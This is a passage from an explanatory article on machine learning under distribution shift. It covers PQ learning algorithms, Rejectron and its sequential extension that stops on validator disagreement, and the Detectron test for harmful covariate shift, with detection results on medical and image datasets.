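One method from Klivans and colleagues compares the training and deployment data on the averages of the measurements, of their squares and of products of several measurements. It rejects the deployment set if any of these averages differ too much, and otherwise uses a polynomial fitted to the training data. Another method locates a linear boundary very precisely, then checks that few deployment inputs fall in the narrow region where the boundary could still lie. Both are efficient for some classes of rules,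 including linear boundaries and small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time of any such method must grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

A test that compares averages can reject a whole set because of a tiny, harmless change. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) remove outliers instead. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose squared value is much larger on average in the deployment data than in the training data. Where the squared value is very large, almost all the inputs must be outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and searches again. This method gave the first PQ learning algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of measurements,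 again for Gaussian or similarly simple training data.

An algorithm that is "efficient" in this sense can still be very slow. For linear boundaries with noisy labels, the running time is the number of measurements raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴. When ε is 10%, that power is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Stopping partway through a sequence

A robot or a self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions, and one bad action can lead it into situations it has never seen. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to this case. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations in the new one. For example, a car maker might have dashcam videos and steering data from one city, but only dashcam videos from another.

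Applying Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the data required by the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron instead uses a small set of validators, alternative policies that also match the expert's recorded actions. The system follows its main policy while every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. It rarely stops in the training environment, and until it stops in the new one, its expected cost is close to the expert's. For policies without randomness, the data required do not grow directly with the number of steps, but they grow with the complexity of the policies and the largest possible total cost.

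For policies that choose actions at random, the system adds up small differences between action probabilities and stops when the total passes a limit. No efficient algorithm with a guarantee is known for that version, so Goel, Pei and Wang tested a heuristic, which has no guarantee, in a simulated lunar landing. The training landings had no wind, but the new environment did. With 30 landings from each environment and three validators, the system almost never handed control to the expert when there was no wind and did so much more often when there was, which supports the basic idea.

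### Obstacles for large networks

Rejectron's search takes a lot of computation. To find a rule that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees elsewhere, it fits a classifier to n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each deployment input with its label reversed. With 50,000 training images, that makes about 2.5 billion examples per round. The proof also requires the best possible fit, which ordinary network training does not guarantee.

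A more basic problem is that large networks are too flexible for the guarantee to be useful. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training images has a VC dimension of at least n, and the bound on rejections then exceeds 100%. Rejectron will also reject every deployment image, including ordinary ones, if a network can keep all its training labels while giving any deployment image a different label. The later efficient algorithms avoid this by restricting both the rules and the distribution of the training inputs, but neither restriction holds for a deep network that reads X-rays.

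### A practical test for harmful shift

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron's search for disagreement into an alarm for harmful shift, called Detectron. Detectron takes a trained classifier and a small batch of unlabelled deployment inputs, and trains a new classifier to match the training labels while disagreeing with the original on the batch. With 50 deployment inputs, each disagreement counts 1/51 as much as one correct training label, so all 50 together count for less than a single training example. This weighting replaces Rejectron's thousands of copies of the training examples. Training stops early if accuracy on ordinary held-out data falls by more than 5%. Detectron trains up to five new classifiers in sequence, each to disagree with the original on the inputs where all the earlier ones still agreed with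 it.

Flexible networks can learn to disagree even on unshifted data, so Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 unshifted batches of the same size as the deployment batch. It reports a shift if the networks disagree more on the deployment batch than on 95% of the unshifted batches. A second version instead compares the entropy of the networks' averaged predictions.

The table shows how often the entropy version detected three natural shifts at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the best result among seven other methods, and the best method can differ between rows.

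| Shift | Deployment inputs | Detectron | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected small photographs | 10 | 35% | 33% |
| | 50 | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 42% |
| | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| | 50 | 100% | 98% |

The advantage was greatest with few inputs and a large shift. On the photographs, ten inputs were too few for any method to be reliable.

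Disagreement also worked as a reject rule. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, accuracy rose on the photographs where all of them still agreed, in both the original data and the new collection. However, the test gives no bound on selective risk. The theorem behind it requires separate deployment inputs for training the new classifiers and for measuring disagreement, but the practical version uses the same inputs for both to avoid splitting a small batch.

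The hospital can run the 100 reference rounds before deployment, but each new batch requires more training. Training for too long makes the new classifiers disagree on almost everything, with or without a shift, so the difference that triggers the alarm disappears. The test can also miss a harmful shift if the original model is too simple, because the new classifiers may then be unable to disagree with it on inputs it gets wrong.
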